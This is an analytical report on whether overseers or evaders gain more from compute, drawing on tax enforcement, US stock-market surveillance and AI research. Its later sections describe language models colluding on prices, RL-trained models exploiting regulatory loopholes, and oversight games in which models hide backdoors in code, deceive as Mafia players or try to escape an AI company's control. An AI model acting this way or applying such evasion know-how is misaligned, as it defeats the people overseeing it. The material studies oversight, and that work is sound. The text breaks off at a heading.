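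Such a judge limits the value of extra compute, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 31 per cent of generated schemes work, as with o1-preview, and o3 screens them with the error rates in the table. Of 100 schemes, it would pass about 30 good ones and 23 bad ones, so about 43 per cent of those it passes would be bad. A thousand times the compute would yield a thousand times as many schemes, with the same share of bad ones, and a lawyer would still have to check each. AISI's finding that extra compute does little where feedback is weak seems to apply here.

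That limits both sides, though not equally. A planner needs only one good scheme for a client, while the authority would like to find them all. But the state can prohibit any scheme that looks as if it might survive in court, without knowing whether it would.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on 2026 models. On related tasks, newer models are very good at arithmetic but less dependable when the facts are messy.

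PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) compares models' estimates of American households' taxes and benefits with those of PolicyEngine's own software. At the end of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led with 95.0 per cent exact matches, at less than three cents per household. GPT-6 Luna scored 92.1 per cent for a fifth of a cent. GPT-6 Astra cost about 60 times as much as Luna and scored slightly lower. So for ordinary returns, a small taxpayer can already buy nearly the best calculation available, and spending more wouldn't improve it much.

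Real clients give their advisers contradictory information. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into standard tax problems, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The models could decline to answer, but the four most accurate ones did so at most 15 per cent of the time. In 63 to 76 per cent of cases, they gave the answer to the original problem. When asked to check the facts instead of computing the tax, the same models caught 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions. One extra call to the model therefore fixed most of the problem, and it lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. A little more inference compute helped a lot here because the researchers knew what to have the models check.

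Longer assignments also require noticing issues the client didn't ask about. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells AI training data, contains 50 simulated tax assignments. In one, a homeowner is choosing between two dates for selling a flat. An AI agent correctly found that both dates qualified for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that the homeowner would stop qualifying some months after the later date, which would matter if the sale fell through.

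### When planner and auditor adapt

When tax planners use AI to find loopholes, tax authorities have a reason to use it to close them, and several researchers have simulated the result. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, translated parts of American, Irish, Dutch and European law into computer code. A program then tried thousands of ways for a multinational company to set up subsidiaries and license a patent to them. All the structures it compared did business in the same four countries with the same revenue, so under a neutral tax system they should have earned similar profits after tax. Instead, their profits clustered at distinct levels. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch law used in the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a real arrangement that saved companies billions of dollars between roughly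 2000 and 2020.

The method shows a legislator which provisions create a loophole, but the researchers already knew which loophole they were looking for and chose the laws accordingly. The method also requires translating law into code, which is slow and expensive. The same requirement limits earlier work by Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and others at MIT, who in 2015 and 2016 simulated evasion schemes and audit policies that evolve in response to each other. Because the schemes kept changing, a detector trained on last year's schemes would gradually have become out of date.

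Hemberg and O'Reilly later supervised an MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025), that replaced the hand-built rules with language models. One model acts as a tax planner and proposes transactions that reduce both tax and suspicion. Another acts as an auditor and writes patterns for detecting them. They compete over a scheme called iBOB, which uses partnerships to make an asset seem to have cost more than it did, so that selling it produces little taxable gain. The planner found more effective versions of iBOB than those already known, and the auditor wrote more precise patterns in response. The advantage shifted back and forth between them, which suggests that the contest has no natural winner, but a direct test of the compute argument would give the two models unequal computing budgets.

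The largest experiment of this kind covers many sorts of regulation. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which meant rewarding it for outcomes such as money saved, and never told it to look for loopholes. After each round they banned the exploits it had found and continued training.

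The model found 61 per cent of the loopholes that authorities had closed in reality, and 80 per cent in a simulation of profit shifting by multinationals. The untrained model, sampled the same number of times, found 54 per cent overall, so training added seven percentage points. Four other models, some much smaller, found 46 to 52 per cent. All five are small enough for an ordinary company to run, which suggests that a planner needs little compute to rediscover most known loopholes.

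The model may have remembered some of these loopholes, since they are public. However, it also found about half of the loopholes that researchers planted in invented rules, which it can't have read about. A bigger limitation is that another language model judged whether each strategy succeeded, and real courts are stricter.

In five of the simulations, Liu and colleagues kept prohibiting exploits for 100 rounds. The model kept finding more, often by rewording an old trick to satisfy the latest prohibition. They conclude that patching does not reach a stable end point. But most of the highest scores came early, and many later strategies scored low, so the prohibitions may have made exploiting the rules less profitable without ending it, which would be enough for a tax authority.

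### What the authorities run

Tax authorities mostly use AI to choose whom to investigate. In Britain, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) has signed a £175 million contract with Quantexa. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, HMRC's records sit in many old systems, and the new platform will link them to one another and to outside data to reveal networks of companies and people hiding fraud. Britain's tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid, is £46.8 billion, so the contract would pay for itself by closing 0.4 per cent of the gap for one year. The government has also promised 5,500 more compliance staff. According to *HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025), HMRC also intends to give caseworkers AI that summarises documents and answers questions about a case.

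*AI in Transfer Pricing* (2026), a review of how AI is changing the taxation of multinationals, reports that the IRS runs machine learning over every large partnership's return. For tax year 2021, the system selected 82 high-risk returns for specialists to examine. That is a small number given an American tax gap of nearly $700 billion a year, though large partnerships account for only part of the gap. Austria's system flagged far more cases, 375,000 in 2023, and brought in about €185 million. That is roughly €490 a case, which looks more like correcting ordinary returns than defeating elaborate schemes.

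The IRS is adopting AI faster than it is adding controls. It has hundreds of uses for AI and hasn't yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to a report covered in Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026). In November, an IRS official said the agency was trying out an AI agent for the later stages of fraud cases, after existing models have flagged a return. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) reports that the agent will assemble the case and a person will decide it.

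The companies under scrutiny have similar tools. Multinationals use AI to write the documents that justify the prices their subsidiaries charge each other. Those prices determine where the profits appear. *AI in Transfer Pricing* notes that if companies know how an authority's risk model works, they can simulate it and adjust their arrangements before filing. Keeping the model secret would protect it, but taxpayers have a right to reasons for decisions against them. A British tribunal has criticised HMRC for refusing to disclose how one compliance team used language models.

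### From a flag to a payment

Detecting tax evasion raises revenue only if the tax authority acts on it. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, a summary of research on tax administration, describes a study of "ghost firms" in an Indian state, which exist only on paper and sell fake invoices that real businesses use to claim deductions. Machine learning identified these firms accurately, but tax collections did not rise significantly. The model predicted proxies for fraud that did not always amount to a provable offence, and audit teams had too little time and faced too many procedural obstacles to follow up.

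Ecuador's tax authority identified the ghost firms' clients instead. Within three months those clients had made back payments of $20.6 million, an increase of 81 per cent. The difference probably arose because clients are real businesses with money and a reputation to lose, whereas ghost firms can disappear. The result is evidence for good targeting and prompt follow-up, but not necessarily for AI.

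Other countries show how much depends on what officials do with a prediction. In Senegal, officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if an algorithm had chosen it than if an inspector had, and the audits chosen by inspectors uncovered more evasion. In Italy, researchers estimated that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by 38 per cent. In Paraguay, an algorithm for choosing which shipments to inspect is expected to raise the share of inspections that find fraud from 18 to 73 per cent while cutting full inspections by about 70 per cent. These figures imply that inspectors would find about 22 frauds for every 18 they found before.

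A tax authority short of inspectors would benefit from a system like Paraguay's even if the authority found no more fraud, because the system frees staff for other work. But once a system flags more cases than staff can pursue, as in India, more compute only lengthens the queue. In the contest model, this means the overseer gains almost nothing from additional compute.

### How large a fine has to be

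A tax authority that catches few evaders can still discourage evasion if the punishment is large enough. The economist Gary Becker set out the general argument in 1968, and Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied it to income tax in 1972.

Suppose that an evader saves *G* in tax, that the chance of detection is *p*, and that anyone caught has to pay a total of *F*, including the tax itself. The evader's average profit is

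$$G - pF$$

which is negative only if *F* is greater than *G*/*p*. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, *F* must exceed 20 times *G*. Someone who evades $10,000 would have to face a bill of more than $200,000, made up of the original tax and a penalty of over 19 times that amount.

This changes what counts as a loss for an overseer. The table applies the condition to some of the invented contests from the start of this report, in which the evader had 100 times the overseer's compute.

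| Overseer's chance of catching the evader | Total bill needed to deter, as a multiple of the tax evaded |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100 |
| 5% (Becker-style example) | 20 |
| 24% | 4.2 |
| 76% | 1.3 |

Even a tax authority that catches only one evader in 100 could deter evasion if the law allowed a bill of more than 100 times the tax. Higher penalties can also offset an increase in the evader's computing power without the authority adding any of its own. If better AI halves the chance of detection from 5 to 2.5 per cent, doubling the bill from 20 to 40 times the tax keeps the expected bill equal to the tax.

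The calculation assumes a risk-neutral evader, who cares only about the average result. Most people dislike risk and would evade less, but in Allingham and Sandmo's model, stopping them from evading altogether takes the same fine as for a risk-neutral person, because hiding the first few dollars puts so little at risk that even a cautious person is hardly deterred by it.

No ordinary tax system has fines this high. The American civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 per cent of the unpaid tax, so an evader who is caught owes 1.75 times the tax. That bill, without interest charges or the threat of prison, would deter a risk-neutral evader only if the chance of detection were above 57 per cent. Most people nevertheless pay most of their tax, partly because employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the authority, so anyone who omits them is very likely to be caught.

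Another may be that people copy those around them. In *Controlling tax evasion fluctuations* (2008), a simulation of taxpayers who influence their neighbours, auditing 0.5 per cent of them with a small penalty was enough to prevent most surges in evasion. Auditing 90 per cent with a penalty 50 times as severe still didn't eliminate evasion. If real taxpayers behave like that, a little enforcement would achieve most of what much heavier enforcement could.

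Legislatures have good reasons to limit fines. Courts may strike down a punishment out of proportion to the offence, and a bankrupt evader can't pay 20 times the tax. Large fines also multiply the harm from mistakes. If an authority wrongly accused one honest taxpayer in 1,000 of evading $10,000, bills of 20 times the tax would cost honest taxpayers an average of $200 each, compared with $17.50 under the American fraud penalty. The Dutch tax authority's algorithm made such mistakes in the childcare benefits scandal, where it discriminated by ethnicity and severely harmed the families it singled out.

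Fines work even less well against avoidance. A taxpayer who discloses a scheme that has a reasonable basis, and then loses, may owe only the tax already due plus interest. The scheme is then worth trying whatever the chance of detection, unless the adviser's fee is too high. A scheme that costs $9,000 for nine hours of a lawyer's time makes no sense for someone who would save $5,000. If AI brings the fee down to a few dollars, many more people could afford to try.

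### Disclosure and changing the law

Governments therefore rely on other powers against avoidance, such as making taxpayers disclose it. American taxpayers have to tell the IRS if they use a listed scheme or one with certain suspicious features, such as an unusually large loss. This gives the IRS information that no amount of computing could extract from an ordinary return. These rules can also catch schemes that nobody has seen before, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues expect they would catch o1-preview's.

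The state can also close the loophole. A software company that fixes a flaw still has to get the fix onto every machine, whereas a change in tax law applies to everyone from the day it takes effect. Shapiro (2026) argues in *Posting Through the Singularity* that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do. If so, a finance ministry could run them on a bill before the legislature passes it. Liu and colleagues suggest the same use for their method, with experts checking the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 of their schemes to IRS researchers and published only five, hoping to help the authority more than the planners.

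Besides closing loopholes one at a time, many countries have adopted a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities disregard a scheme whose main purpose is to avoid tax, even if it complies with every specific provision. Such a rule should be harder to evade than the prohibitions in Liu and colleagues' simulations, because rewording a trick doesn't change its purpose. But honest businesses can no longer tell from the text alone what the law allows, and courts have more work because they must judge each scheme's purpose.

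Closing a tax scheme takes time. The Double Irish lasted about two decades, although it was notorious for much of that period. The investment firm AQR had already popularized a strategy that helps wealthy people cut the tax on their ordinary income by September 2026, when Natarajan (2026), in *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown*, reported a sign that the American authorities were preparing to act against it. Planners can use AI to find the next scheme in days, while a new regulation has to go through drafting, public consultation and possibly a court challenge.

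AI can slow that process further. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS and the Treasury are receiving an overwhelming number of public comments on proposed tax rules, many of them written by AI. American agencies have to consider commenters' significant points before finishing a rule, and a court can overturn the rule if they don't. Anyone who profits from a loophole can therefore use computing power to delay its closure, without having to find another loophole.

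Some loopholes also survive because legislators want them. The 2017 American tax law contained a break for oil and gas investment partnerships, which *Hacking the Tax Code* lists among provisions that benefit lobbyists' clients. Only Congress could repeal that provision, however quickly an IRS model found it.

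## Surveillance of the US stock market

Tax authorities mostly learn what people did from returns filed months later. Stock-market regulators have fresher information, because nearly every order leaves an electronic record. But traders generate hundreds of billions of these records a day, and for years each exchange kept its own.

Trading firms have had faster computers than their regulators for decades, because a few millionths of a second can decide which firm gets a trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, responded by requiring the firms to hand over data rather than by trying to match their computers. If the side with more computing power wins, collecting data should not have been enough to oversee these firms.

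### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared within minutes. Most of it soon came back, and the event was over in under an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published preliminary findings twelve days later and their full findings on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010).

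They concluded that the trouble began when one large investor set out to sell more than $4 billion worth of E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, published by WatersTechnology, explains that the investor used a program to sell the 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold even faster into a falling market. Other traders, who profit from price differences between markets, then spread the fall from futures to shares.

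Regulators were slow partly because they lacked data. For the preliminary report they collected prices and volumes for 19 billion shares, along with the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). But Gensler (2023), by then chair of the SEC, recalled that they had no consolidated order data readily available. They therefore couldn't accurately rebuild the order books, the lists of all offers to buy and sell waiting at each moment. A faster computer would have sped up the analysis but couldn't have supplied the missing orders.

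### Navinder Sarao

The 2010 report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who had been trading E-minis that day from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors charged him in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders you intend to cancel.

Sarao's program placed several large sell orders slightly above the market price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders too, so that other traders could see them but rarely accept them. The orders looked like heavy selling, which pushed the price down, and Sarao profited from the fall. On the day of the crash, the orders totaled almost $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all the sell orders in the market. Prosecutors counted over 19,000 changes to the orders before he cancelled them.

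He did this with an ordinary computer and commercial trading software that he had asked programmers to adapt. The firms he fooled had far better equipment. The exchange had recorded all his orders and had already questioned him about some of them. Even so, the CFTC's case depended on a tip from another trader, who had noticed the pattern while replaying old market data.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to pay about $38.6 million, three times his gains from the fraud. That multiple would deter a risk-neutral trader only if regulators caught more than a third of such schemes. How much he contributed to the crash is less clear. In *The Flash Crash*, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

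The case shows that a market manipulator doesn't need much compute. It is weaker evidence about who usually wins, because regulators only know about the manipulators they have caught. A better-equipped firm that was more careful about what it put in writing might have escaped their notice.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders for American shares and stock options, now called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The organisations responsible for building it, nearly all of them exchanges, told the SEC that it was not fully in place until July 2024, fourteen years after the proposal, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

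Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares. The broker reports receiving the order and, if it sends the order to an exchange, reports that too. The exchange reports that the order has arrived and what happens to it next, such as a trade, a change or a cancellation. The CAT's computers use identifiers in these reports to link the events into a chain, and give the chain a single number. An investigator can then follow the order from start to finish, even if it passed through several firms.

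Each customer also has a code, which a two-step process generates from their Social Security number. The code is the same at every broker but doesn't reveal the number. Because of worries about privacy and hacking, the CAT no longer collects names, addresses or years of birth, so an investigator has to ask the broker who a customer is.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms, runs the database through a subsidiary. FINRA and the exchanges jointly control the company that pays for it. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) complains that this arrangement gives too much power to the exchanges, which are businesses as well as regulators. Important decisions need 19 of 28 votes, and two exchange groups can have enough votes to block one. FINRA has a single vote, although it oversees the more than 40 per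 cent of share trading that happens off exchanges.

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the CAT to process 58 billion records per trading day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 610 billion per trading day. One reason is that options traders constantly update their quotes. The SEC calculates that the median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. A trading firm needs very little compute to generate quotes, but somebody has to store and process them all. So regulated firms can greatly increase the compute their overseer needs without trying to evade anything.

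The CAT also has gaps that more compute can't fill. The SEC built it in response to the flash crash, which started in the futures market. But the CAT doesn't cover futures, which are the CFTC's responsibility, so Sarao's E-mini orders wouldn't appear in it.

Clock accuracy is another limit. Under rules the SEC proposed in November 2026, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two brokers' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast trader to place and cancel many orders. The identifiers would still show the sequence of events within one order. But if two unrelated orders reached different brokers at nearly the same time, an investigator might be unable to tell which came first.

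### What it costs

In *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal judge compared the CAT's costs with what the SEC had expected (Brasher, 2025). The table combines those figures with the volumes and later budget that the SEC reports.

| | SEC's expectation in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
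| Cost to run for a year | $36.5–55 million | Nearly $200 million in 2023; $248 million budgeted for 2025 |
| Records per trading day | 58 billion | About 610 billion in 2024 |

Much of the rise in running costs came from volume, because the CAT had to process more than ten times as many records as planned. The 2025 budget works out at about $1.60 per million records, using the volume for 2024, compared with about $3.80 at the top of the SEC's original range.

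By 2026 the budget had fallen to about $147 million, or about 0.7 cents for every $10,000 of shares traded, based on FINRA's reported trading volumes for 2025. FINRA and the exchanges also pay for their own work on the data. Even so, the American securities industry can afford to give its regulators this much computing power, and the argument has been about who within the industry should pay.

The exchanges and FINRA financed the CAT with $915 million in loans, expecting to recover part of the money from brokers. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the CAT's charge for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange. For trades made off the exchanges, FINRA would pay the exchange's share. But the SEC allowed the exchanges to pass their share on to the brokers.

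Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the formula in court. In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck it down, but did not decide whether the CAT itself was legal. Judge Brasher wrote that the SEC had failed to explain why brokers might now have to pay everything, when its earlier plan had required both sides to contribute. The SEC had also relied on its 2016 economic analysis, even though the real costs were several times higher.

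The SEC then tried to make the system cheaper. It relaxed some requirements in September 2025, as InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports, and in March 2026 it approved further savings and a new two-year funding model. This model keeps the three-way split, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, and brokers began receiving invoices again for trades made from May. Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association went back to the same court and asked it to suspend the new model. In late May, SIFMA, another large trade group, asked to file a brief supporting their request (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

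On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of the CAT and paying for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. The American Securities Association, which had called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the proposal, according to Randall (2026), *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA had already supported funding through Congress.

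The industry would probably still bear the cost, because the SEC charges fees on sales of securities to recover the money Congress gives it. The change would make the budget harder to challenge in the way Citadel did, but Congress could cut the budget.

The lawsuits show that a regulated firm can put an overseer's computing budget at risk without having more compute than the overseer. The trading firms may not have been trying to escape surveillance. The court agreed with their complaint about the SEC's reasoning, and the costs had gone far beyond the estimates.

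### Searching for manipulation

FINRA uses CAT data to look for spoofing, insider trading and other abuses, and to decide what to examine when it inspects a firm. Traditional surveillance programs apply rules written by people. For example, a rule might flag anyone who places a large sell order, buys shares and then cancels the sell order within a second. A trader who guesses this rule can evade it by waiting two seconds before canceling.

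In 2022 FINRA described how it was adding deep learning to its surveillance for manipulation. Deep learning uses large neural networks, which can learn to recognise manipulation from examples that analysts have labelled. A network can weigh many features of the trading together, so there may be no single threshold for a manipulator to stay below. But it may miss a scheme unlike any of those examples.

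False alarms are a bigger problem when there is so much to search. As an invented example, suppose a program examines 10 million bursts of trading a day, of which 100 are manipulative. If it catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one innocent burst in 1,000, it will produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Even an accurate program can therefore leave analysts with far more alerts than they can investigate. The Indian tax authority had the same difficulty when its system identified more ghost firms than its staff could pursue.

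Better data can reduce both missed cases and false alarms. FINRA says it has used the customer codes to find suspicious trading through accounts at different brokers that had no other apparent connection in the CAT. In other cases, the codes showed that suspicious-looking trading had an innocent explanation, so FINRA could close the matter without asking brokers for more information. Investigators could have found some of the connections without the codes, but only with a lot of work and repeated requests to firms. The exchanges and FINRA recently considered dropping the codes to save money but decided against it.

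FINRA doesn't say in its letter how many alerts its programs produce, how many lead to cases or how much machine learning has improved the results. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether FINRA would catch more manipulators by buying more compute, hiring more analysts or collecting more data.

### Collusion without an agreement

Trading records show what someone did, but often not why. American law defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before the trade takes place. Honest traders cancel orders all the time, so a high cancellation rate proves little. In Sarao's case, prosecutors had emails in which he asked programmers for features that would stop his orders from being filled.

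Price-fixing law has a similar requirement. Competitors break the law if they agree to keep prices high, but generally not if each keeps them high after independently realizing that cutting them would start a price war. This distinction is already hard to apply to people, and it becomes harder when trading programs learn on their own to avoid competing with one another.

The economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this possibility in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper. They simulated a market in which several trading programs have better information than other traders about what an asset is worth. The programs learn by trial and error which trades are most profitable. They cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. Yet they learn to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which earns them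 more money.

A simpler example than theirs shows why restraint is profitable. Suppose two traders know a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent. Each wants to buy a lot, but the more they buy in total, the less they earn on each share.

| | Trader A buys | Trader B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 | 40,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
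| Both hold back | 30,000 | 30,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 45,000 | 30,000 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

If both traders hold back, each earns $2,000 more than if they competed. Trader A could make another $2,250 by buying more while B holds back. But if B responds by competing in the next two rounds, A earns $4,000 less in those rounds than if both had kept holding back, which is more than A gained. Holding back hurts other investors because it makes the share price less accurate. The price should rise by $1.20, but it rises by 80 cents when the traders compete and by only 60 cents when they hold back.

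Dou and colleagues found that programs can learn this kind of retaliation by themselves. A program has no access to its rivals' orders, but an unusual price suggests that one of them has traded too much, and the program responds by trading more aggressively for a while. This fails if there is too much random trading by others, because the program then can't distinguish cheating from chance.

When there is a lot of random trading, the programs can hold back for a different reason, which the economists call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program tries an aggressive trade and loses money through bad luck. It may never trade aggressively again, so it never gets the results that would correct its error. If an aggressive trade does well through good luck, the program repeats it and soon learns that it is less profitable than it seemed. The errors that remain uncorrected therefore tend to make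 the programs more cautious. If all the programs learn in this way, they all compete less, without any threat of retaliation.

None of this requires much computing power. The programs use Q-learning, a decades-old method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. More advanced AI can behave similarly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and the researchers found that they did so partly to avoid price wars. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how high the prices went.

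These are simulations with a few programs in a fairly stable market. Real stock markets have many traders using different methods, and a newcomer could profit by competing harder. However, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence in another industry when they studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations were each other's only local competitor, profit margins rose if both had adopted the software but not if only one had.

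A regulator with a copy of the trading programs could run them in a simulation, make one of them trade more aggressively and see whether the others retaliated. This would take some compute, but above all it would take access to the programs, which the CAT doesn't provide. Retaliation wouldn't prove that anyone had made an agreement. And programs that hold back because of artificial stupidity wouldn't retaliate, so the test would miss them. In the contest model, the overseer's built-in advantage under current law is close to zero, and multiplying its compute would make almost no difference.

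Legislators could change this by holding firms responsible for the effects of their trading programs, regardless of intent. Deciding which effects to prohibit would be difficult. Large investors have always bought slowly to avoid pushing up the price, and a program that has learned to do the same isn't necessarily colluding with anyone.

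## Experiments in which weaker models oversee stronger ones

Researchers have one AI model try to do something forbidden without being caught while another tries to stop it, then repeat the test with stronger or weaker models. This is close to rerunning the flash crash with a better-equipped SEC, or repeating a tax audit with a less able auditor, neither of which is possible.

As AI models improve, their work becomes harder for people to check, so several AI companies hope to use models they trust to oversee stronger ones they don't. Researchers call this scalable oversight. The overseer is weaker by design, so the plan would fail if the more capable side always won.

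In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chances of winning depend on the capability of both sides. They had 15 language models play four games against one another, with each model playing both the overseer (the "Guard") and the evader ("Houdini").

### Elo ratings

The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the chance that one beats the other. If the overseer's rating is *r*<sub>o</sub> and the evader's is *r*<sub>e</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

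$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_e - r_o)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the overseer's rating is 400 points lower, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10<sup>1</sup>), or about 9 per cent. At 200 points lower it is 24 per cent, and at 800 points lower it is 1 per cent. The choice of 400 is a chess convention. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between ratings.

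The researchers counted how often each overseer beat each evader in a game, then found the ratings that best fit those results. Each model got separate ratings as an overseer and as an evader, because a model that deceives well may be bad at noticing deception.

They also measured each model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. These ratings are convenient because they exist for nearly every well-known model, but they partly measure how much people like a model's answers rather than how capable it is.

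### Too weak to play, improving, saturated

Engels and colleagues expected the rating in any particular game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below some level, a model can't really play. A toddler who doesn't know the legal moves loses every game of chess, and a slightly brighter toddler does too. Above that level, more ability brings better play. Eventually the player can't improve any further, as happens very early in noughts and crosses. With *g* for the general rating, the rating in the game is

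$$r(g) = \begin{cases} r_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ r_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ r_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the general ratings at which improvement starts and stops, and *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the game ratings on the two flat stretches. The slope *m* is how many points of game rating a player gains for each extra point of general rating. In the contest model, a saturated player is one that no longer gains anything from extra compute.

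They tested this on Counting-to-21, a simple game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The opponent can't prevent this, because however many numbers it says, the first player can say enough to bring the total for the two turns to five.

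Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. All three phases appeared. The weakest models' programs often broke the rules, the middling ones improved roughly linearly, and the best ones had found the winning strategy. Among the best, ratings were consistently higher for going first than for going second. A player who goes second against perfect play loses, however capable it is, so the built-in advantage of going first decides this game once both sides are good enough.

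A few models fell well off the curve. The researchers suspect that these models' general ratings were misleading because people had liked their answers for reasons other than intelligence.

### Mafia and Debate

Mafia is a party game about finding a liar. In the researchers' version, five villagers (the overseers) face one Mafia player (the evader) whose identity they don't know. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager. Each day the survivors talk in three rounds and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they eliminate the Mafia player before only one villager is left. Otherwise, the Mafia player wins.

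Models' ratings in both roles rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, but they improved faster at catching liars as villagers than at lying as Mafia. This result holds only for games with five villagers and one Mafia player. The researchers warn that the slopes might change if two Mafia players could collude or if the villagers differed in ability.

In Debate, the evader plays two debaters who argue for opposing answers to a question, and the overseer judges which answer is right. The debaters have three rounds to argue and reply to each other. If the question is about a text, the overseer can't read that text, which imitates a person relying on experts who know more. The questions come from four collections, and the main results use one that tests common misconceptions.

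More capable judges chose the right answer more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges, which is roughly what the inventors of debate hoped for. A likely reason is that one of the two debaters always defends the truth, so greater persuasiveness helps the judge about as much as it hinders.

The other two games are Backdoor Code, in which a model hides a fault in a program that another model reviews, and Wargames, a simulated struggle over whether a model escapes an AI company's control.

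### What a gap in ability costs

The slopes determine how much an overseer suffers from being less capable. Suppose the overseer gains *m*<sub>o</sub> points in the game for each point of general rating, and the evader gains *m*<sub>e</sub>. If the overseer's general rating is *g* and the evader's is higher by Δ, the overseer's lead in the game is

$$r_o - r_e = b + (m_o - m_e)\,g - m_e\,\Delta$$

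where *b* is the overseer's lead when both sides have a general rating of zero. The ability gap Δ appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by the evader's slope. So the damage depends on how well the evader can turn its extra ability into better play.

When an overseer and an evader would be evenly matched at the same general ability, but the evader's general ability is 400 points higher, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the evader's slope. If the slope is 1, the overseer wins 9 per cent of the time. If it is 0.5, the evader gains only 200 points in the game, and the overseer wins 24 per cent of the time. If it is zero, as in Debate, the evader gains no advantage, and the overseer wins half the time.

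The middle term describes what happens when both sides' models improve at the same pace. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's slope is steeper, so its chances improve as the models do. In Backdoor Code, the evader's slope is steeper. Overseers had higher ratings than evaders in that game, but evaders would eventually overtake them if the trends continued as models improved.

Engels and colleagues conclude that designers of oversight systems should look for a contest in which overseers start ahead, gain a lot from being more capable, and face opponents who gain little from it. Such a contest can make up for a good deal of the overseers' missing capability.

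### Overseeing in steps

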